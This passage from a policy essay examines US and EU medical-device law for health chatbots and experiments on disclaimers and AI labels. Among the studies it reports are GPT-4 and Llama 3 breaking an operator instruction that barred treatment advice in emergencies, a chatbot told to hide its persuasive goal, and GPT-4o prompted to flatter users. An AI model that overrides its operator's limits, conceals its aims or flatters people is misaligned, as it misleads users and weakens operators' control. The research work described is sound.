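A second exemption covers some software that advises health professionals. The version in force is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, which replaced the guidance issued on 6 January. To escape the definition of a device, a software function has to meet all four of these criteria:

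1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
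4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Each criterion depends on what the maker intends, but the FDA applies it largely by looking at the software's inputs, outputs and users. A small change in any of these can therefore change whether the software is a medical device.

| Software function | Treatment under the January 2026 guidance | Reason |
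|---|---|---|
| Lists treatment options for heart failure for a doctor | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis | Meets all four criteria |
| Gives the same recommendations to the patient | Device | The user is not a professional |
| Predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event for a doctor | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | One output, but the doctor has time to consider it |
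| Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours | Device | Time-critical |
| Drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment for a doctor to finalise | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | A doctor reviews and revises the plan |
| Does the same but also analyses brain scans | Device | Uses medical images |

A function that gives a single specific recommendation still fails the third criterion. But the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. This is enforcement discretion, which the agency can reverse without Congress changing the law.

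The time limit comes from the FDA's concern about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. A doctor treating a patient in cardiac arrest has no time to check the reasoning behind a recommendation, so showing that reasoning does not help.

The boilerplate objection applies less well to the fourth criterion, because a maker cannot easily satisfy it with one line of small print. The FDA recommends describing the intended patients, the required inputs, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and the results of clinical studies. The software should also flag missing data for the particular patient. Some developers may have to test whether doctors can use this information. Most of what the FDA recommends is wording, but producing it takes work on the product, and a language model that cannot reliably explain its own answers may not meet the criterion.

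The exemption does not extend to software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers. The guidance treats these as meeting the definition of a device, though other FDA policies may spare low-risk ones from enforcement. Read alone, that would seem to cover any consumer chatbot that tells someone which medicine to take, but the chatbot's maker can reply that it never intended the function, and the answer again depends on how 21 CFR 801.4 defines intended use.

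### Can an instruction keep a model within the exemption?

A maker that wants to stay out of device law could instruct its model to behave like exempt software. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether this works, using the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3, which are now several generations old. The study appeared as a preprint in September 2024 and in a journal in March 2025.

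Every conversation began with the same instruction, which described the model as a decision support tool in a doctor's office that had no FDA authorisation because it did not meet the criteria for a medical device. It allowed the model to support a professional's judgment but not to replace or direct it. It specifically barred the model from telling the professional what to diagnose or how to treat, especially when an illness was severe and time-critical.

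The researchers then made three requests in each of five clinical settings. They first asked for preventive care advice, then described an emergency suited to the setting: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, acute stroke or opioid overdose. The last request was a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They repeated each set five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request.

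| Request | GPT-4: device-like answers | Llama 3: device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from a desperate intern | 80% | 36% |

Despite its zero result, Llama 3 started to give device-like advice in four preventive care conversations, then replaced the text with an apology. A separate filter appears to have blocked the answers after the model had begun writing them.

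The intern's plea drew fewer device-like answers than the plain description of an emergency, and the models broke the instruction without being tricked. Every conversation included the instruction, so the study cannot show how much worse the models would have done without it. Llama 3 stayed within the limits in about half of the emergencies, perhaps partly because of the instruction.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. Many were things a bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. Others, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, were suitable only for trained staff. The judgment seems generous, because the preprint's table lists aspirin as Llama 3's suggestion for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose, where it is useless or may do harm.

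The January 2026 guidance would probably not keep these answers outside device law, because its leniency towards single recommendations does not extend to emergencies, the part of the test that the models failed. Yet a model that followed the instruction perfectly would have withheld the advice to give naloxone, so in an emergency the answer that keeps software outside device law may be worse for the patient.

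The study supports the second step of the boilerplate objection, that output stays much the same when the wording changes. The wording it tested was an instruction to the model itself, which should influence behaviour more than a notice on a website, but the instruction still failed in every emergency scenario tested with GPT-4.

### Intended purpose in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its manufacturer intends people to use it for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. EU device law, unlike EU medicines law, has no separate test based on what a product does. The regulation defines the intended purpose by the label, the instructions for use, promotional and sales material, and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. Unlike 21 CFR 801.4, this list does not mention the product's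 design or the manufacturer's knowledge of how people use it.

The leading case predates the regulation. Brain Products, a German company, tried to stop a competitor, BioSemi, from selling ActiveTwo, a system that records the electrical activity of the human brain. BioSemi had not certified ActiveTwo as a medical device and said it did not intend the system for medical use. Brain Products argued that ActiveTwo was a medical device anyway, because the directive then in force covered products for investigating "a physiological process" without requiring the investigation to be medical.

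In November 2012, the Court of Justice accepted BioSemi's reading in case C-219/11, ruling that a product for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The court pointed out that some sports equipment also measures how the body works, and that requiring medical certification for all of it would make no sense. It added that using software in a medical setting does not make it a medical device, because the manufacturer must define its purpose as specifically medical.

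Under *Brain Products*, the manufacturer's purpose is decisive, but a disclaimer does not cancel everything else the manufacturer communicates. A later judgment, *Snitem* (2017), concerned software that used a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. The court held that this function was a medical device even though the software did not act on the body. A manufacturer that offers such a function offers it for a medical purpose, and it is hard to see how a disclaimer saying "not a medical device" could change that.

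The EU's guidance on software, which the Medical Device Coordination Group of national regulators revised in June 2025, is similar. Its criteria are whether the software does more with data than store, transmit or simply search it, whether it does so for the benefit of individual patients, and whether the manufacturer's purpose fits the legal definition. A disclaimer does not settle the matter at any step. It is one statement of purpose among several, and it carries less weight when the instructions or advertisements describe a medical function. The regulation also forbids manufacturers from misleading users about a device's intended purpose.

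A general chatbot is harder to classify this way. The regulation's recitals exclude general-purpose software, even when people use it in health care, as well as lifestyle and well-being software. If a chatbot's maker advertises no medical function, the chatbot does not become a device just because millions of patients use it for diagnosis. In the United States, the maker's knowledge of that use can count as evidence of intended use, but it has no obvious place in the European definition.

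### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, the company's announcement, says users can connect medical records and wellness apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. ChatGPT can then help them understand recent test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, or compare insurance. The company says the product should support medical care, not replace it, and "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

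American law would treat that sentence as evidence of intended use, but there is also evidence on the other side. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT questions about health and wellness, so it knows about the demand. The product is designed to take in personal medical records. Its marketing showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms, according to Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?*.

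The wellness exemption clearly covers planning a workout. Explaining an abnormal blood test to the person who took it is much closer to diagnosis, even if the explanation ends with advice to see a doctor.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, an independent study, tested how well the product judges how urgently someone needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases across 21 areas of medicine. The researchers ran each case under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses, varying details such as the patient's race and sex, barriers to care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms.

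ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. But it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours, instead of a visit to an emergency department, for patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) or impending respiratory failure.

In borderline cases, the odds that the recommendation would shift, usually towards less urgent care, were 11.7 times as high when family or friends minimised the symptoms, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Messages directing suicidal users to crisis services appeared more often when the patient described no specific method than when they described one, the reverse of what most clinicians would want. Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect, but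 the study could not rule out differences large enough to matter.

The test used written cases rather than real patients, who might add details or ask follow-up questions. The 960 responses came from only 60 cases, so one badly handled emergency could account for up to 16 errors. Even so, the test shows that a product whose maker disclaims diagnosis will tell a user with dangerous symptoms how long it is safe to wait.

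General chatbots have done better on a narrower test. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on patients' respiratory questions. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. The cases and scoring differed from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so the better results do not show that OpenAI has fixed the problem. But the three models' results suggest that error rates vary enough between models for premarket testing to give buyers useful information.

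### The case for classifying chatbots by function

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a May 2026 essay by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argues that the FDA could already regulate ChatGPT Health. The Act covers a product if even one of its functions is for diagnosis or prevention, and the agency can consider evidence beyond OpenAI's marketing. People will predictably use the product to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a strange mark on the skin. Martin and Peile conclude that offering it without guardrails against such use is a design choice, and therefore evidence of what OpenAI intends.

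The last step is the weakest. A search engine has no guardrail against questions about moles either, and few people would call it a medical device. If failing to prevent a use always meant intending it, almost any source of information could qualify. Martin and Peile make a stronger argument when they distinguish ChatGPT Health from a site like WebMD because it tailors its answers to records the user has uploaded. OpenAI built and advertised that feature, and named the product "Health".

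Max Ostermann and colleagues similarly argued in December 2025 that if a chatbot functions as a therapist, regulators should treat it as a medical device, whatever its maker calls it. In its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, the research institute Data & Society cites research on everyday use to argue that the usual notion of intended use no longer fits well, because people regularly use language models as mental health tools.

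The current system also treats therapy software inconsistently, because a company that is open about its product's medical purpose takes on more regulation than one that is not. Limbic, which offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent, takes part in an FDA pilot that lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation, MedTech Dive reported. A companion chatbot might have much the same conversation with a depressed user, but its maker might never deal with the FDA because it sells the chatbot as entertainment.

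The intended-use rule influences what companies build, which counts against step 1 of the boilerplate objection, that firms change only their wording. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies build tools for administrative tasks, or software that follows established guidelines, while they wait to learn what the FDA will require. As a result, the rule may be steering careful companies away from clinical tasks that general chatbots perform every day.

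### Objections to regulating by function

One objection to regulating by stated purpose is that a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) point out in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* that clinical machine learning used to involve a model trained for one job, whereas language models learn from diverse and nonspecific data. The FDA normally authorises a device for a specific indication, but a chatbot will answer questions far outside any indication its maker might choose. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that even a model adapted to one medical task keeps general capabilities that conflict with the EU's approach to risk management, which requires providers to define and estimate a product's risks.

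American law partly addresses this problem, because the FDA regulates individual software functions and allows one product to combine device and non-device functions. A hospital program can have one screen for billing and another for reading scans. In a chatbot, though, the same text box serves every function, and a conversation about dinner can turn into one about insulin. The maker would need software that recognises the change and applies different controls. Such software is feasible, but it will miss some medical conversations and mistake some ordinary ones for medical.

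Device approval also assumes a fairly stable product. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that under EU and UK rules, makers are expected to assess and validate changes before releasing them. The FDA can approve a plan for future updates, but only within set bounds. A small company that builds a health app on another firm's model may find that the model has suddenly changed. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) observes that performance can also drift without any distinct modification.

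Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators could get around these problems by creating a category for "generalized" decision support that is not tied to one indication, or by assessing the firm instead of each device. Either approach would suit chatbots better than the current system. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to evaluate safety and effectiveness across so many uses.

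The objection with the most direct consequences for patients is that regulating every health answer could cut off useful information. If authorisation is slow or expensive, the cheapest way to comply is to make the chatbot refuse. Someone with no doctor to call would lose a plain explanation of a test result, and a bystander at an overdose might lose the advice to give naloxone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include model developers, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to beneficial tools.

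This is a good argument against treating all health information alike, but a weaker one against regulating particular functions. Explaining what potassium does in the body carries little risk, while telling someone with diabetic ketoacidosis to wait a day can kill them, even if the answer is labeled as information. A rule limited to tasks such as triage and dosing would not affect most of the ordinary questions that the 230 million weekly users ask.

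Gizmodo's *More Than 40 Million People Use ChatGPT Daily for Healthcare Advice* reports that OpenAI wants a clearer regulatory pathway for consumer medical devices that use AI and has urged the FDA to work with industry on a "clear and workable" policy. Meanwhile, AI developers have dropped many of the medical disclaimers their chatbots once gave, and private plaintiffs have begun to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's medical advice.

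### The FDA's position

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. None of them used generative AI as of the agency's statement to MedTech Dive, made after August 2026. MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as currently outside the FDA's purview. That is hard to reconcile with the January guidance on recommendations to patients, unless the FDA accepts the makers' account of what their chatbots are for or has decided not to enforce the rules against them.

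On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device centre, said in a press release that inviting public comment would launch "a transparent process" (FDA, 2026). The paper does not change policy. It also leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers, according to the agency's page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

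The paper proposes ranking risk by what the software does and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The first scale runs from giving information without directing any action, to directing an action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. ChatGPT Health's advice on whether to go to hospital would rank fairly high on both scales, whatever OpenAI said about diagnosis in its announcement.

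But this ranking applies only to software that is already a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices. A maker's stated purpose can therefore still keep a product out of the risk assessment, even if the product would score badly in it.

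For products that do enter, the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A product would first take standard tests of knowledge and safety, then undergo clinical checks, such as sessions with actors playing patients or silent runs alongside real care. The agency would evaluate the finished product rather than the underlying model, though model developers could voluntarily file confidential information for device makers to cite. It is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, writes that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

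Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November. Formal policy may still be years away. Covington notes that after the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the agency took two years to produce an action plan and several more to issue the main guidance.

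## What disclaimers and AI labels do to the people who read them

OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment protects patients only if reading it changes what they do, and the third step of the boilerplate objection is that it doesn't.

A disclaimer or label can fail at four points. Suppose again that a chatbot gives a man with chest pain a diagnosis and a dose under the line "This is not medical advice". He may not notice the line, or he may read it without understanding that no doctor has checked the answer. He may understand that and trust the answer just as much. Or he may trust it less and take the pills anyway, because he has nothing else to go on. Most experiments on disclaimers measure only one or two of these outcomes, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the next.

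A warning can also change behaviour for the worse. If the chatbot had rightly told the man to call an ambulance, a warning that made him hesitate would have harmed him.

### Warnings on supplements and mutual funds

American sellers of dietary supplements have used a similar notice since the 1990s. A 1994 law lets them make certain claims about a product if they add, in bold type, "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration". They must also say that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. The agency restated the requirement in its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), after several requests to change the rule on where the notice must appear.

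Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston reviewed studies of how consumers react to the FDA disclaimer on supplements. According to Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, people either failed to notice the disclaimer or said it had not changed their view of the product. Randomised comparisons found little difference in what people thought of products with and without it. Many still believed that the FDA had evaluated a product after reading that it had not.

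The notice therefore failed to get noticed, understood or trusted. According to the trade magazine MM+M, many consumers dismissed it as "a mandatory statement of liability protection". The same review found that people did think a product safer if the FDA had approved it. So they care about the agency's opinion, but they don't learn from a line of bold type that the agency hasn't given one.

The standard warning in mutual fund advertisements is easier to understand, but it fails at a later step, when readers decide whether to invest. Funds often advertise high past returns, which are a poor guide to future ones, so the SEC requires a warning that past returns do not guarantee future returns. *Worthless Warnings?* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010) tested that wording in an experiment. It neither made people less willing to invest in the advertised fund nor lowered the returns they expected.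 A stronger warning, that funds with high returns generally do not keep them up, worked much better. The experiment measured intentions and expectations, not what people did with their savings.

Investors don't expect a guarantee, so they can accept the SEC's sentence and still believe that past returns are an excellent guide. The stronger sentence states that past returns are a poor guide. "AI can make mistakes" has the same weakness as the SEC's wording, because a reader can agree with it and still think the chatbot is right nearly all the time.

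Financial Advisor magazine reported that the three researchers' study recommended a stronger warning, though the two who teach law leaned towards banning advertisements of past performance.

Kesten Green is more pessimistic about compulsory disclaimers in general. Green's review found 18 relevant experiments. The disclaimers increased confusion in all of them, and were ineffective or harmful in the 15 that looked at perceptions, attitudes or decisions. The results for the stronger fund warning suggest that the wording governments choose causes some of these failures.

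### Telling people they are dealing with a machine

Some notices only identify the speaker and give no information about quality. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. Experiments on this kind of disclosure have found both a very large effect and almost no effect.

In a field experiment that measured what real customers bought, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019, *Machines vs. Humans*) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a highly structured sales call from either a human worker or a chatbot. When customers did not know that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they learned this before the conversation began, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They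 thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though its competence had not changed.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested written arguments instead. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies that few people had firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

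The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support differed by 0.11 points between readers who saw the AI label and those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Judgements of accuracy and willingness to share the message did not differ significantly either. Older readers were a partial exception, because messages with the AI label persuaded them about three points less than messages with the human label. Readers had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those who saw the AI version believed it.

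A label has more time to affect people in a live conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. They instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that persuasion was its goal. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the EU's label for AI-generated content, then a banner throughout the chat. A third saw the same label, but on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

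Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice and 13.1 points with the AI label. The label made no measurable difference, although nearly everyone who had seen it remembered it, and the statistical test ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Quoting the instructions cut the increase roughly in half, to 6.3 points.

| Experiment | What people believed without the notice | What the notice told them | Effect |
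|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Probably that a person was calling | The caller is a chatbot | Purchases fell by more than 79.7% |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 39% thought a human wrote the message, 31% thought AI did | An expert AI model wrote it | No significant change in persuasion |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, AI label | 98–99% knew it was a chatbot | It is AI | No significant change in persuasion |
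| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, instructions | As above, but with less awareness of an attempt to persuade | What the chatbot has instructions to do | Persuasion fell by about half |

The British label probably had no effect because readers already knew the information in it. That cannot explain the American result, because the American label changed what many readers believed about the author. It still didn't change their view of the argument. A fact about drug prices is as good from an AI as from a policy expert, and the label also described the AI as an expert.

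Someone buying a financial product over the telephone depends much more on the caller. The customer cannot easily check the pitch, so they have to judge whether the caller knows the product and cares about their interests. Learning that the caller is a machine is directly relevant to both judgments. The customer can also easily refuse to buy, whereas the British participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages before they could move on. In everyday life, some people might close the chat as soon as they saw the label, which the experiment could not detect.

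The sales result may also be out of date. The effect was weaker among customers with experience of AI, who must be far more common now than in 2019. A bank that disclosed its bots today might lose fewer sales.

Other studies of AI labels have had mixed results, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). In one experiment, people who learned that AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. In another, people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source of either. A label might well change the second result, because legal clients care who advises them, but many would then be giving up the advice they had preferred.

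### Warnings on chatbot answers

Most chatbot warnings are about errors. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared the usual warning with cards that demand more of the reader. All 500 American participants viewed the same five health conversations with a chatbot. For 116 of them, the only notice was "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first went through the cards, each of which described a risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it.

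The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations, which is considered small to medium. But they did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a gap that could easily be chance. The cards did raise confidence among people who already knew more about AI. People who knew less lost more trust than that group did, without becoming any surer of when to rely on a chatbot.

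The cards were closer to a short lesson than to a disclaimer. Participants had to wait five seconds on each card, say how important it was and write down their thoughts after each set. A company that required this before every health question would soon lose customers. Because every participant saw some kind of warning, the experiment cannot show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect by itself. It also did not measure whether anyone acted on medical advice.

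Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured what people did with AI advice, though in a laboratory task. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered, read advice from GPT-4o that might be right or wrong, and answered again, with a bonus for correct answers. Some saw a disclaimer encouraging them to verify the advice, some saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, and some saw it without the final answer.

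These measures generally made people follow wrong advice less often, but also made them ignore more good advice. Only the disclaimer improved the balance between the two, and only on the logic questions. This may be because readers can check a logic question by working through it again, but can't count the hidden beans in a jar. If so, a warning to verify an answer is most useful to people who can verify it, and a patient who asks a chatbot for a dose usually can't.

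The test questions require no knowledge of law, so this is at best indirect evidence about "not legal advice". Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested the wordings "not medical advice" and "not financial advice" more directly, but in an exploratory study of only 52 people. Moving the notice or printing it in bold made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, not far below the 3.23 to 3.40 from people who had seen one, so asking users whether a disclaimer affected them is evidently a poor way to find out.

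### Reminders that a companion is not human

Lawmakers have gone furthest with notices for companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship. Twelve American states now have laws on them, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares how often eleven of the states require a reminder that the user is talking to AI:

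| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No repeated reminder | Every three hours |

California requires a notice to adults only where a "reasonable person" standard calls for one, while Washington requires it in every context, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). In California and Oregon, the reminder to minors must also suggest taking a break, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

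New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires a notice when an interaction begins, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours if it continues. Someone who talks to an AI companion for two hours every evening would see only the opening notice each evening.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the rule, said that people who know they are talking to an AI still begin to treat it as a person. In his view, a reminder "interrupts that process" of forming an attachment (BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025)). This argument is more careful than the one for ordinary AI labels. It does not depend on users being confused, so the finding that people already know they are talking to a chatbot does not refute it.

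Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminders may be useless or harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their reasons. Several studies show that people with chatbot companions know they are talking to a chatbot and become strongly attached anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge or tease them. Confiding increases closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is supposed to weaken. Telling a lonely person that their only source of support is not a person may also make them lonelier. In extreme cases, the researchers warn, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

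Some evidence supports the point about distress. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), an analysis of posts by Character.AI users, describes a user whose chatbot had claimed to be real. The user wanted this to be true and was upset to know that it was not. But the chatbot's false claim had helped cause the distress, so the case supports banning such claims at least as much as it supports dropping reminders. Posts like these cannot show how common the reaction is.

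The point about confiding is less certain. PsyPost reports an experiment in which people disclosed modestly more about themselves to a chatbot introduced as human, so reminding users that a chatbot is an AI might make them confide less. Seeing a chatbot as human-like may also affect users' relationships with other people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but people who saw it as more human-like reported a greater effect on their dealings with other humans. The trial did not randomise how human-like people found the companion, so this link may not be causal.

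*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Its 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner, a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human" throughout the conversation, a third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw that warning plus a statement that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

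The "not human" banner made no detectable difference to anything the researchers measured, including how understood and cared for people felt. The two warnings about flattery slightly lowered trust (*d* between −0.11 and −0.18) and made people a little less likely to say they would come back. Neither warning reliably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to apologise and repair the relationship. The data are consistent with a small benefit on the first of these two measures, but not a large one.

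The warning about flattery had surprisingly little effect here, given that disclosing instructions halved persuasion in the British experiment. This may be because the British card quoted that particular chatbot's instructions, while the American banner described only what the chatbot "may" do. People may also resist a stranger's opinion about public policy more readily than praise for their own conduct.

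This was a single eight-turn conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. It shows that a banner does not undo a chatbot's pull on people within a few minutes, but not how a reminder every three hours affects someone who has confided in the same character for months. Nobody appears to have published a trial of that, so both the hope behind the laws and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's fear remain largely untested. A companion app company could run one by randomly varying the reminders among consenting adults and tracking their loneliness and time on the app for several months.

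New York has gone beyond notices. From 1 January 2027, a law that Governor Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 bars companion chatbots from using twelve features with minors, including flattery and simulated emotional relationships, according to *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026).

### Could a disclaimer make the advice worse?

A notice might affect the adviser who gives it even if it has no effect on readers. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied this with advisers who had a conflict of interest. In experiments of this type, one person advises another on a number that is hard to judge, such as the value of the coins in a jar, and earns more if the other person guesses too high. The researchers compared the advice people gave when this incentive was secret with the advice they gave when they had to disclose it.

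Disclosure made the advice more biased, and the people receiving it discounted it, but not enough. The researchers proposed two mechanisms, which they tested further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less obliged to hold back once they have warned the other person. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect. For example, an adviser who thinks a jar is worth $18 and expects the client to subtract $4 can say $22.

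Later experiments give mixed evidence on how general this effect is. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review several in which disclosure reduced bias because advisers had a reputation to protect, could be punished, or belonged to a profession that puts clients first. They object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying, whereas a dishonest adviser can deny wrongdoing if an honest one could have given the same advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that compulsory disclosure could make matters worse even when advisers had reputations, and that competition for clients might make disclosure unnecessary.

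The psychological mechanism does not apply directly to a language model. A banner that a website adds around a model's answers is not part of the model's input, so it cannot change what the model writes. If the developer puts the disclaimer in the model's instructions, the model's answers may change, but there is no particular reason to expect a feeling of moral licence.

It could apply to the people who run the company. A product manager who knows that every page reads "not medical advice" may feel easier about letting the model name a dose. There is also a purely commercial effect: if a notice reduces the company's legal risk, each bad answer costs it less, and it has less reason to pay for better ones. The safe harbour that the Business Council of New York State proposed would create this incentive. Companies also have the deniability that Cain and Banker emphasise, because it is rarely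 possible to show that a particular wrong answer resulted from a decision to cut corners.

Two differences weaken the comparison. First, "AI can make mistakes" discloses fallibility, not a conflict of interest. A closer equivalent would be a notice that a chatbot earns commission on the products it recommends. Second, unlike most advisers in a laboratory, a large company keeps records, faces regulators and deals with the same customers repeatedly. The backfire is still plausible for a firm that deploys a model, but these experiments studied individual advisers, not companies.

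### What made some notices work

A notice has to arrive before the decision it is meant to influence. In the telephone experiment, sales fell less when customers learned later in the call that they had been talking to a bot. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary from the study's publisher, presents AI mainly as a way to increase sales. Late disclosure is good advice for a seller, but it is also a loophole in any rule that requires disclosure without specifying when, because a company can comply and still keep many of the sales it would have lost by disclosing early. With companion chatbots, by contrast, some reminders may need to be delayed. Laestadius wants research on when to pause them, because a reminder in the middle of a distressing conversation may do the most harm.

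In the health experiment, cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about AI risks in general (*d* = −0.26), while explaining how language models work added little. The cards also made people less inclined to use a chatbot instead of a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

Because a health warning is the same on every health answer, it cannot help readers tell a good answer from a bad one, but a signal tied to the individual answer can. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, and suggests that software could detect and highlight such contradictions. This would be more work for a developer than printing a fixed sentence, and harder for a legislature to prescribe.

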